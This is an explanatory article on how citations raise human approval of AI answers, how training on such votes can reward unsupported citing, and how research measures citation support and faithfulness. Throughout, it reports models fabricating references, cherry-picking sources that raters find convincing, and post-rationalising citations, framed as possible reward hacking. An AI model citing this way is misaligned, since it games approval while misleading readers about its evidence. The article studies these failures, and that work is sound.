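# How citations and displayed evidence raise approval of unsupported AI answers

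## Cited answers and how human approval trains a model

Many AI systems that answer questions attach citations, which are markers, links or references that show where a claim comes from. Suppose someone asks such a system what temperature water boils at on the summit of Mont Blanc and gets two answers. The first gives about 84 °C, because the air pressure there is little more than half that at sea level, and has no citations. The second gives 93 °C and links to an alpine club, a physics encyclopedia and a weather service. The three pages exist, but none of them gives the boiling point on Mont Blanc. A rater (a person whose scores or votes developers use to evaluate or train a model) reads both answers, opens no links and picks the second.

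The choice is understandable, because people who give a source have usually looked something up, and a reader who doubts the figure can follow a link, which the plain answer doesn't offer. But a link should support the claim beside it, meaning that the source, as written, states or implies that claim. These three links don't, and the answer that included them won the vote anyway. The same could happen with a quotation, a precise figure, the name of a study, or anything else an answer displays as grounds for a claim. Developers train models partly on votes like this one, so if the mistake is common enough, training could make models better at producing answers that look sourced without improving the sourcing.

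### Where the references come from

A language model stores what it learns in its parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts, and these don't record which document each piece of knowledge came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) described this lack of provenance as an open research problem and paired a model with a searchable store of text. A retriever finds passages relevant to the question, and the model uses them as part of its input when it writes the answer. The paper compared a version that used the same passages throughout an answer with one that could switch passages at each token (a word or piece of a word). The term "retrieval-augmented generation" now covers almost any system that searches and then writes, including generative search engines, which search the web and write a single answer with links.

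*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an early system of this type, which the same team also trained on votes. The team gave GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, a summary of its past actions and the text of the current page, and had to reply with a command such as search, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll or quote. The quote command stored an extract from the page as a reference, with the page's title and domain. Browsing stopped when the model issued the command to end it or reached a limit on actions or on the total length of the references. The model then received the question and the stored extracts and wrote an answer with numbered markers pointing to them.

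The program accepted a quotation only if it found the words on the page, so WebGPT could not invent its references. The program did not check the sentence before each citation marker, which the model wrote freely. Nakano and colleagues report that the remaining false statements without support in the sources were typically errors in paraphrasing or combining material. A statement can also be false when a source supports it. When asked whether a wish made in a dream will succeed, WebGPT replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true, and it quoted an unreliable web page as support.

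A model can also write references without searching. Its training text contains many bibliographies, and references have a regular form, so a model asked for sources will usually produce authors, a year, a title and a journal that look right together. Sometimes the cited work exists, but when it does not, the citation is fabricated. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied references of this kind in case law, science and medicine, and points out that an evaluator who does not check cannot tell the fabricated ones from the real ones. Checking here means opening the source and comparing it with the claim, which takes more than hovering over a link or clicking on it and glancing at the page.

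### From votes to a reward

Developers usually train models on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that became standard. The team hired 40 contractors, had them write good answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on about 13,000 prompts. Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer. Finally, the reward model took over from the contractors and scored new answers to about 31,000 prompts without human labels, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues note that this fits the model to the stated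 preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

WebGPT's raters probably worked harder than most. They compared pairs of answers, each with its extracts, and spent about ten minutes on a pair. They were told to judge whether a reliable reference or common knowledge supported a claim, not whether it was true, which would have required independent research. Raters could mark the support for each claim, rate the trustworthiness of the sources and compare the answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. For most of the project, though, the interface required the full procedure only a tenth of the time, and training used only the overall verdict. The team merged "much better" with "better" and treated a tie as half a win for each side. They also tried training the reward model to predict some of the finer annotations,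 but this did not significantly improve its accuracy. The reward model therefore learned about sourcing from the raters only through about 16,000 comparisons, each reduced to better, worse or equal.

A reward model needs a rule that connects its scores with such verdicts. The common choice is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each answer has a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

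P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of 1/(1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it about 88%. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, notes that adding the same constant to every score changes nothing. A score therefore has meaning only in comparison. It measures how an answer would fare against another answer to the same question, not whether the answer is true or supported. To fit the scores, training minimises −log P for the answer that the rater chose, averaged over all the pairs. This quantity is large when the reward model gave the chosen answer a low probability, so those pairs change the scores most.

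The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the gap in reward from raters' choices. Suppose that when two answers differ only in whether they include links, raters choose the one with links 73 times in 100. The best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is very nearly 1, so the reward model will learn to add about one point for links. What the linked pages contain affects this number only if it affected the raters' choices.

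Developers can use reinforcement learning to change a language model's weights so that its answers score higher on a reward model. Nakano and colleagues got better results from a simpler method, sampling 64 answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Raters preferred the result to the same model's ordinary answers 68% of the time. Both methods shift the system's output toward whatever the reward model scores highly. Most reinforcement learning recipes subtract a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the reward is, as Lambert writes, "at best a proxy objective" and optimising too much against it spoils the output.

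A third method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) applied it to people's preferences about citations, using 1,206 training pairs and five models, and reports an average improvement of 5.76%.

It is harder to say how much of a current model's behaviour comes from votes. The Bradley–Terry recipe is still in use. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training general-purpose reasoning models, uses it to train a reward model built on a 72-billion-parameter language model and treats the score as a proxy for response quality. But RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Lambert lists it alongside imitation of written answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with a checkable result, such as mathematics, and adds that feedback from AI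 systems has replaced some of the raters' work, although leading laboratories still guard their human preference data. Ordinary users also vote, through thumbs-up buttons and side-by-side answers in AI products.

Lambert also describes preference training as largely a matter of style. Citations fit this description badly because, although including a small number or a blue link is a stylistic choice, whether the citation supports the claim depends on the contents of the cited document.

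### When the score and the aim part ways

Reward hacking means scoring well on a proxy while doing worse on what the proxy stands for. It requires no intention to cheat. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which compares a proxy reward function with the true one over a set of policies, or ways of behaving. The pair of functions is hackable if they rank any two policies in the set in opposite orders.

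Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally worth cleaning. If the owner rewards it only for cleaning the attic, a clean attic scores higher than a clean bedroom and kitchen together, though the owner would prefer the two clean rooms. If the reward covers the attic and the bedroom, it never scores a worse result above a better one, even though it omits the kitchen. Whether a proxy can safely leave out one room therefore depends on the other rooms in the house.

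For cited answers, the proxy is an answer that looks sourced, and the aim is an answer that is sourced. Naboulsi, who draws this contrast, adds that the difference shows only when someone checks. If raters prefer an answer with three links that do not support its claim to one with a single link that does, the proxy and the aim rank the two answers in opposite orders, which is the reversal in the definition.

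However, such reversals are almost always possible. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every possible policy is considered, including randomised ones, two reward functions always allow a reversal unless one of them is constant or both rank all policies the same way. Approval is therefore almost certainly hackable in principle, and the interesting question is whether training actually leads a model to a policy that earns more approval but less true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition suited to this question, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than some baseline policy. In its traffic example, self-driving cars rewarded for average speed block the on-ramps of a highway. Traffic already on the highway flows freely, but the cars on the ramps stand still, and the outcome is worse than with ordinary human driving.

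The two definitions can disagree about citations. Suppose training on votes raises the share of supported claims from 50% to 60% but also adds many links that support nothing. Skalse's definition still counts this as hacking if raters would choose the answer with those links over one with fewer and better links. Under the later definition, no hacking has occurred if the model is judged by its share of supported claims, because that share is higher than before training.

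### The argument in numbered steps

The case for expecting trouble from votes on cited answers has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Citations raise approval whether or not they support the claim.
2. Raters seldom check.
3. Many citations do not support their claims.
4. So training on approval can reward unsupported citing.

In the first premise, approval means any favourable response, such as a trust rating, a quality score or a vote for one answer over another. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to take this premise seriously. It found that votes favoured answers with more citations, even when the citations were irrelevant, though the paper calls this analysis purely correlational.

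The second premise matters because the first would fail if enough raters checked. A calculation with invented numbers shows roughly how many that would take. Suppose raters who do not check pick the answer with unsupported links 73% of the time, as above, and raters who check pick it 20% of the time. If one rater in ten checks, raters still pick the answer in about 68% of comparisons, and the best-fitting gap shrinks only from 1 to about 0.74. The advantage vanishes when about 43% of raters check. Even then, the reward model must be able to distinguish a supporting link from an empty one. If its input contains the link but not the page behind it, it often cannot, and can at best learn one average bonus for all links.

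The damage from an average bonus for links depends on the third premise. If nearly every link supported its claim, rewarding links would mostly reward support, and raters who trusted an answer's appearance would seldom be wrong. Training could still make links less reliable, because rewarding them can teach a model to add links where it has no good source.

The conclusion is about what training can reward, and it does not establish that training has made any particular model cite badly. Naboulsi's answer to whether fabricated citations are reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven", partly because a model that simply follows an instruction to cite would produce the same results. Nakano and colleagues had already written in 2021 that their own procedure encouraged models to cherry-pick references that labelers would find convincing, whether or not these gave a fair picture of the evidence.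 Checking citations would not catch this, since a cherry-picked source may well support the claim it is cited for.

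## The ways a citation can fail

There are five things to check about a citation: whether the source exists, whether the link leads to it, whether it is on topic, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true. These checks get harder in roughly that order, and a citation can pass any of them and fail the next.

A model might claim that water boils at 93 °C on the summit of Mont Blanc and cite a handbook of alpine physics that does not exist. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark of citations in Chinese legal research reports, gives a real example, in which an AI-written report cited a "Public Data Management Regulation" as legal authority. The title sounds official, but the benchmark's checking system could not match it to any statute, judicial interpretation or regulation.

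A citation can also name a real source but link to something else. When *PaperAsk* (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for the bibliographic entries of ten real papers at once, 35% of the responses contained made-up preprint numbers that belonged to different papers. Links can also stop working. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, sort dead links using the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They call a link stale if the archive holds a copy from any date, and hallucinated if it holds none. This method can mislabel a real page as hallucinated if the page vanished before anyone archived it.

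A citation can fail even when its link works. Suppose an AI answer includes the claim that water boils at 93 °C on top of Mont Blanc. The cited page might be about something else, such as the maker of Montblanc fountain pens, if the model went by the name alone. Or the page might be on the topic but not support the claim. For example, a physics encyclopedia might have a table of boiling points that lists 93 °C for an altitude of 2,000 metres, while the summit is at about 4,800. A hurried reader who searched the page for "93" would find it and probably be satisfied. Finally, the page might support the claim completely but be wrong, as a hiking blog would be if it stated that water boils at 93 °C on the summit.

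Few audits cover all five questions. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, test whether the link works, whether the page is on the topic, and whether it supports the facts, numbers and dates in the claim. They call the last test "Fact Check" and its result "factual accuracy", but the judge compares the claim only with the cited page, so the hiking blog would pass. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the reliability of the source. An audit that checks only whether the cited source exists can miss most of the failures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 45.2% of the models' legal citations pointed to a real provision that did not support the claim, and only 1.6% to one that did not exist.

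### Attribution and truth

The standard definition of support comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. They call a statement, s, "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies source passages, P, and an ordinary reader would agree that "According to P, s". The test deliberately leaves out whether s is true. If a hiking blog says that water boils at 93 °C on Mont Blanc, the sentence "According to the hiking blog, water boils at 93 °C on Mont Blanc" passes even if the figure is wrong. Rashkin and colleagues treat the quality of the source as something to measure separately.

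An annotator needs to know what s means before applying the test. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about George Harrison's first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, and then how old he was when it came out. The system replies that he was 25. The reply alone doesn't identify the person or the album, so the annotator first reads it as a full sentence, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source doesn't contain the number 25, but it gives his date of birth as February 1943 and the release date as November 1968. Those dates imply that he was 25, so the source supports the statement.

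It can be hard to judge whether a source supports a claim that it only implies. Another example adds up the running times of three films, 178, 179 and 201 minutes, to get 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy. To accept this, a reader must know that these three films make up the trilogy and assume that all three figures are for the cinema versions. Rashkin and colleagues had five annotators judge each item because of cases like this. Under their strict instructions, however, an output did not count as fully attributable if it changed a slight detail or left out important context.

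An answer can therefore be supported but false, or true but unsupported. The second happens when an answer gives the correct 84 °C but links to an alpine club page that lists no boiling points. A grader with an answer key would give that answer full marks. For this reason, *Citation Failure* (2025) separates the two faults, calling an invalid answer a "response failure" and using "citation failure" only for faults in the citations themselves.

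A false claim with a faithful citation is harder to deal with, because the model has reported its source correctly but chosen an unsuitable one. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) score the choice of source separately, so a personal blog can be acceptable for an everyday cooking question but not for a medical one. Even a source that looks suitable can mislead without saying anything false. In *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe an answer that recommends a product based on a paid affiliate's review. The review supports the recommendation, but a reader who doesn't know about the payment will think the review is independent.

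### Citation recall and citation precision

An answer usually makes many claims, so researchers need a way to score all its citations together. The usual pair of measures comes from Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. Citation recall is the share of an answer's statements that the sources cited for them fully support:

citation recall = fully supported statements / all statements about the external world

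Here, each sentence counts as a statement. Liu and colleagues exclude questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself, but they require a source for everything else, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

Citation precision is the share of citations that help:

citation precision = (T_fs + T_ps) / N

N is the number of citations in the answer, and T_fs is the number that fully support their statement. T_ps is the number that partly support their statement, counted only when all the sources cited for the statement fully support it together and none does so alone. Liu and colleagues count these citations because they didn't want to penalise a system for combining sources. Their example is a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, which needs both of its sources because each supports only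 one of the benefits.

Suppose an answer about an imaginary bridge has five statements and six citations, to pages A to F.

| Statement | What the cited pages contain | Supported? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1931. | A gives the date | Yes | A |
| It is 410 metres long and carries two railway tracks. | B gives the length, C the tracks | Yes, together | B and C |
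| No earlier bridge in the country used welded steel. | D calls it "one of the first" welded bridges | No | None |
| Anna Lind designed it. | No citation | No | None |
| The city repainted it in 2019 for €3 million. | E gives the year and the cost, F only the year | Yes | E |

Three of the five statements have full support, so citation recall is 60%. A and E each fully support their statements, and B and C together support theirs, so four of the six citations count and citation precision is 67%. F gives the right year but gets no credit because E already supports the whole sentence. The statement that Anna Lind designed the bridge may well be true, but it has no citation, so it lowers recall just as a false statement would.

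An answer can easily score well on one measure and badly on the other. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer that cited every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall and very low precision. An answer with one good citation and nineteen uncited statements would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 5%. Liu and colleagues therefore also report the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is 63% for the bridge answer.

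Liu and colleagues used human annotators. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the scoring in a benchmark called ALCE, using a model trained to decide whether one text implies another. For recall, the program joins all the passages cited for a statement and checks whether together they imply it. The statement scores 1 if they do and 0 if they don't or if it has no citation, and recall is the average of these scores. For precision, a citation scores 1 if its statement has a recall of 1 and the citation is not "irrelevant". Gao and colleagues call a citation irrelevant if it cannot support the statement alone and the other citations can support the statement without it.

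ALCE gives the bridge example the same scores, 60% and 67%, if the entailment model makes no mistakes. F is irrelevant in the technical sense, although it is correct and on topic. *ALiiCE* (2024) objects to this because it is reasonable to cite a source that supports half of a sentence.

The two versions of precision can also give different results. If the second statement had a seventh citation, G, that repeated the bridge's length, Liu's rule would count B, C and G, and precision would rise to 5/7, or 71%. Under ALCE's rule, B would become irrelevant because C and G suffice, and G would be irrelevant because B and C suffice. Only A, C and E would still count, so precision would fall to 3/7, or 43%. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their rule overlooks partial support. It does not penalize a redundant source that covers the whole sentence, because human writers often add such sources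 for credibility.

A different problem arises when a claim follows only from combining sources. For example, one page might give Harrison's date of birth and another the album's release date. Neither page contains any part of the claim that he was 25, so a strict annotator following Liu's rule could mark both as giving no support. Precision would then be zero, even though the two pages together prove the claim. ALCE handles this case better, because removing either page leaves the claim unsupported.

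Neither measure has anything to do with truth. An answer that copied the hiking blog and cited it would score 100% on both.

### Quotations that lose their context

A quotation can pass a word-for-word check and still misrepresent its source. Suppose a page contains the sentence "It would be wrong to conclude from this trial that the supplement prevents colds", and an answer quotes it as "the supplement prevents colds". WebGPT's word-for-word check would have accepted the quotation, and a rater who saw only the extract would have had no reason to object. The quotation fails the "according to" test, but the person applying the test will notice only if they read the rest of the sentence.

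Seo and colleagues rate such distortions on a scale from "supported" to "fabricated", which means the source doesn't contain the claim at all. Three labels fall in between. A claim is "amplified" if the answer drops a "may" or a "preliminary", or stretches a narrow finding into a broad one. It is "misattributed" if it comes from a tangential part of the source, and "contradicted" if the source argues the opposite. Most citations in their data were either supported or fabricated. Oddly, their headline failure rate counts only fabricated and misattributed claims, so it leaves out citations whose source argues the opposite, like the one about the supplement.

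### What the model relied on

A model can also write a claim first and look for a source afterwards. In one such method, tested by Gao and colleagues, a model answers without any documents, and a program then cites the best match for each statement from 100 retrieved passages. If that passage states the claim, the citation passes every test described so far, but it doesn't show where the model got the claim.

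In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) describe this as the difference between a correct citation and a faithful one. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the model also retrieved the document and the document had a causal effect on the statement. In their example, a model is asked for the capital of Germany and retrieves two documents. One states that the capital is Berlin, and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model already has the answer in its parameters and cites the first document because it agrees, the text is exactly the same, but the citation is correct and "post-rationalised" rather than faithful. If it cites the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin", the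 citation is post-rationalised and wrong.

A model that looks for a citation after settling on its answer can pick the one page in five that agrees, and a reader who opens that page will find support and never learn about the other four. Finding the source afterwards isn't always a problem. People often write from memory and look up a reference later, and a good source is still good evidence when found this way. If the page supports the claim, the order probably doesn't matter to a reader who only wants to know whether Berlin is the capital of Germany.

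Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, Cohere's large model trained to write answers with citations. They took a short phrase from an answer, such as "Emperor penguin", pasted it into another document and asked the question again. The pasted phrase is not evidence, so it should not affect the citations of a model that cites the documents it used. Command R+ cited the altered document in 57% of cases when it had previously marked that document as relevant but not cited it, and in 12% of cases when the document was chosen at random.

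In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on a much smaller model and added a control without the pasted words. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. After they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, though the Ledger article was still available. Citations moved this way for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of Wikipedia-based questions, 9.1% on a third and 2.9% on a set drawn from the web. These rates are not directly comparable with the 57%, partly because Wallat and colleagues counted only reruns in which the original phrase came back.

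The test shows that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. It doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the model may have read about the Joker in the Ledger article and then cited the wrong page. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) found signs of a similar split between answering and citing in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. They copied internal activity between runs with a relevant document and runs with an irrelevant one, and saw which copies switched the citation on or off. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. The model's internal state at the word where it gave the answer mattered less than they had expected. They tested one small model, mostly on single-fact questions, so larger models may cite differently.

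Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested directly whether models answer from memory. They found a value, such as a date, that was in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it throughout the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that still gives the original value cannot have taken it from the passages. Depending on the model, this happened for between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify, and in the four larger models at least 89% of these claims still carried a citation. The rate also depends on the edit. For one model it was 4.6% when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off. Another limitation is that the method makes the passages contradict the model's memory. Normally the two agree, and then it isn't clear that the claim has a single origin.

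Checking support cannot separate faithful citations from post-rationalised ones when the page agrees with the claim, because the checker sees the same claim and page in both cases. Abbas and colleagues also report that automatic support checkers did no better than chance at picking out the claims from memory, and they give this explanation. But in their experiment the page no longer agreed with the claim, because they had removed the true value. In one model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained it. A good checker should have noticed the contradiction, so this result is better evidence of weak checkers than of anything about faithfulness.

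### What a reader can see without opening the source

Readers can spot some failures in the answer itself, without opening any sources. A marker may have no entry in the reference list, or a claim about last year may cite a book from 1998. A web address can be obviously absurd, like the fountain pen shop, or show that medical advice comes from somebody's personal blog. Readers can also see when a claim has no citation, which is one of the failures that lower recall.

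Wallat and colleagues call references to non-existent documents relatively easy to spot, which is true when a link breaks on clicking. But the non-existent "Public Data Management Regulation" looks fine in a reference list, and readers have to search for it to find that anything is wrong. A dead link also doesn't prove that a document was made up, because the page may once have existed.

To check whether a source supports a claim, the reader needs the source and often a particular part of it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) corrupted legal citations at three levels of difficulty. The easy errors replaced the cited case with a different one, and the medium errors used another case from the same document. The hard errors kept the right case but changed the page number, which a reader can detect only by looking at that page. Gao and colleagues had their systems cite 100-word passages because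 people can check these more easily than the whole web pages that commercial systems cite.

Readers can't tell whether a citation is post-rationalised by opening the source, because the page reads the same whether or not the model used it. The page also may not reveal that a claim is false or that a reviewer was paid, so readers who suspect either have to look elsewhere.

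## Experiments on trust in answers with valid, irrelevant and invented citations

If citations raise approval among readers who open no links, good and bad ones should raise it about equally. Researchers can test whether citations raise approval by randomly assigning people to see the same answer with or without them. This isolates the effect of citations better than counting votes between rival answers, because an answer with more links usually differs from its rival in other ways too.

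### Random links under people's own questions

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) paid 303 people to ask ten questions of their own on a website. GPT-4 answered, the site cut its answers to three sentences, and the participants rated their trust in each one on a slider from 1 to 10. The researchers randomized whether a participant's answers came with zero, one or five citations, and whether the citations were "valid" or random.

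The site, not GPT-4, supplied the citations. It sent each finished answer to Google and used the top results as the valid citations, so "valid" here means that the page was probably on topic, not that anyone had confirmed it supported the answer. For the random citations, the site used web addresses found for earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the moon might cite a page about income tax. In both cases, participants saw only bracketed numbers after the answer and had to hover over a number to see the address.

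Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Both increases over no citations were significant, but the difference between one and five was not. Some people interviewed for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), a study of ways to flag unreliable chatbot answers, wanted "at least 10 good sources". Others thought one credible source was enough, which fits the ratings better.

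To separate valid citations from random ones, Ding and colleagues fitted a regression, which predicts each rating from several factors at once:

trust = baseline + 0.394 × (has citations) − 0.268 × (citations are random) + demographic terms

The terms in brackets are 1 if true and 0 if not. Valid citations therefore add 0.394 points, and random ones add 0.394 − 0.268 = 0.126, about a third as much. The published version, *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), reports in its abstract that the increase in trust "held true even when the citations were random".

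The regression is weak evidence for that claim. Ding and colleagues give a standard error for each coefficient but not for the sum, and they do not directly compare all the answers with random citations to the answers with none. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.3, and 87 people each rated ten answers with random citations, so the standard error for this comparison is roughly 0.1. A gain of 0.126 could easily be due to chance.

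The gain looks larger in the raw averages, where cited answers of both kinds together scored 0.41 points above uncited ones. The two coefficients imply a difference of only 0.28 when weighted by the 110 people who had valid citations and the 87 who had random ones. Ding and colleagues don't explain the mismatch. The demographic adjustments may account for some of it, or the regression may have labelled some people without citations as "random", which would be possible in a design with three citation counts and two citation types. If the raw averages are right and random citations scored 0.268 below valid ones, random citations raised trust by about 0.26.

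Both estimates are also less certain than reported, because the regression treats all 3,040 ratings as independent. Each person gave about ten, and someone who trusts chatbots will tend to rate every answer highly. If two ratings by the same person have a correlation of 0.3 (an illustrative figure), the true standard errors are about √(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 1.9 times the reported ones. The overall effect of citations would still be statistically significant, but the difference between valid and random citations would not, nor would a gain of 0.26 from random ones.

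There is a better argument for the claim in the abstract, based on what participants could see. They hovered over citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any. In the other 90%, valid and random citations looked the same, so they should have had the same effect, apart from any suspicion left over from an earlier hover. Ding and colleagues found no sign of such suspicion: people who had hovered over a random citation did not trust the next few answers less. The hovered answers can't explain the gap of 0.268 across the whole experiment either, because each would need to have lost almost three points. Most of the gap is therefore probably due to chance differences between the people in each group, and for people who don't hover, random citations probably raise trust about as much as valid ones.

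Of the 197 people who had citations, 83 hovered over one at least once, including 59 of the 101 with five citations and 24 of the 96 with one. Ding and colleagues call this checking, though hovering revealed only a web address. Answers with random citations that people had hovered over averaged 7.55, slightly but not significantly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People chose whether to hover, and those who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to do it. Ding and colleagues expected this, because they treat monitoring as a sign of distrust. The lower average therefore doesn't show that seeing the address cancels the benefit of a bad citation.

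### One bad link among several

In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) ran a much larger experiment that gave participants less freedom. They recruited 4,927 people who matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity, and showed everyone answers to the same nine queries, on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries at the top of its search results. One group of 814 people saw the text alone, and another of 785 saw it with clickable references. Other groups saw different additions, such as coloured highlighting to show how certain the system was. Participants rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on seven-point scales, and Li and Aral averaged the five ratings into one trust score.

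References raised trust by an average of 0.091 points on a seven-point scale, equivalent to one person in eleven giving a score one point higher. They raised willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points on the same scale. Both effects are small, but references increased trust more than telling people that the same text came from ordinary search instead of AI, which added 0.043 points.

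Li and Aral's main regression also treats one person's ratings as independent of each other, but they ran a second test that avoids this problem by randomly shuffling participants among the groups 500 times. A difference as large as the real one appeared in 3.0% of the shuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. The effect of references therefore passes the usual 5% threshold, but by a much smaller margin than the main regression suggests.

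When Li and Aral looked at the nine topics separately, references raised trust significantly on only three: jobs replaced by AI, civilian oversight of police, and policies to fight inflation. A small effect that was the same on every topic would produce roughly this result. With about 800 people in each group, an effect of 0.09 on a single topic would be about one and a half standard errors, and would reach significance about a third of the time. Li and Aral also found some statistical evidence that the effect differs between topics, so chance and real differences between topics may both have contributed.

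To test invalid references, the researchers altered the links on seven of the nine topics. Each person in the reference group saw three of these seven answers with an invalid reference and the other four with the original references. Trust was 0.021 points lower with an invalid reference, which was not a significant difference, and willingness to share was 0.008 lower. The abstract describes this result as references increasing trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated".

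Li and Aral's test was narrow, changing only one reference in each answer. On five topics the replacement was a broken link, and on two it was a working link to an irrelevant page. The estimate for broken links is fairly precise, and any loss of trust was probably smaller than about 0.055 points, or some 60% of the trust that references had added. The estimate for irrelevant links is −0.009, but its standard error is 0.066, so the data can't rule out a loss larger than the entire gain from references. No participant saw an answer in which every reference was bad. A broken link is also only a rough stand-in for a fabricated citation, which can look more convincing.

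Participants seem to have paid some attention to the references. Those shown references spent 5.9 seconds longer on each page and made 0.33 more clicks. However, Li and Aral counted every click on the page, including those on the rating scales, so the click count doesn't show how many people opened a source. A bad reference did not significantly change the time or the number of clicks. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, so Li and Aral also tested whether a bad reference there lowered trust in that answer or in later ones. They found no significant effect on either.

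### Sources that contradict a wrong answer

People can rate an answer as trustworthy and still decide not to rely on it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured both trust and reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. In their main experiment, 308 people each answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Before answering each one, they saw a reply from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Each reply included a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. Every participant saw each of these four versions once with a right answer and once with a wrong one.

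Kim and colleagues took the links from Perplexity, a generative search engine, and found that all of the pages were real and relevant and that they tended to be accurate. The sources under wrong answers therefore tended not to support them. For example, an accurate page about Brazil's population contradicts the claim that Brazil has more than two thirds of the continent's people. Someone who opened a source under a wrong answer had a good chance of discovering the mistake.

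| | Right answer, no sources | Right answer, sources | Wrong answer, no sources | Wrong answer, sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with Theta, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Agreed with Theta, explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% | 82.8% | 76.9% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–7), no explanation | 4.55 | 5.50 | 4.92 | 5.43 |
| Quality of justification (1–7), no explanation | 2.58 | 4.45 | 2.81 | 3.90 |
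| Quality of justification (1–7), explanation | 5.52 | 5.99 | 5.51 | 5.44 |

Kim and colleagues found that sources made people more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones, and the difference between the two effects was statistically significant. This finding is the best evidence against the view that citations simply make readers credulous. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Overall, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones because the study used questions that most people in a pilot got wrong.

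When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' rating of how well it was justified from 2.81 to 3.90, even though fewer of them accepted it. Participants who saw sources were also more confident in whatever answer they gave. A model trained on these justification ratings would learn to add links to wrong answers as well as right ones.

When answers included an explanation, however, sources raised the justification score by about half a point for right answers and not at all for wrong ones, so sources would improve ratings of this kind mostly when the answer was right. This comparison is more realistic because most chatbot answers include some explanation. But the result also depends on the source pages being accurate and on some people opening them. Kim and colleagues warn that junk or broken links might instead make a wrong answer look more trustworthy,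 though they did not test this.

The study also recorded clicks on the source links. Participants opened at least one source on 318 of the 1,232 occasions when they had any, and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a mostly accurate source still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click and 19.5% when there were no sources. Clicking wasn't randomised, so the difference between clickers and non-clickers may arise because more careful people click more.

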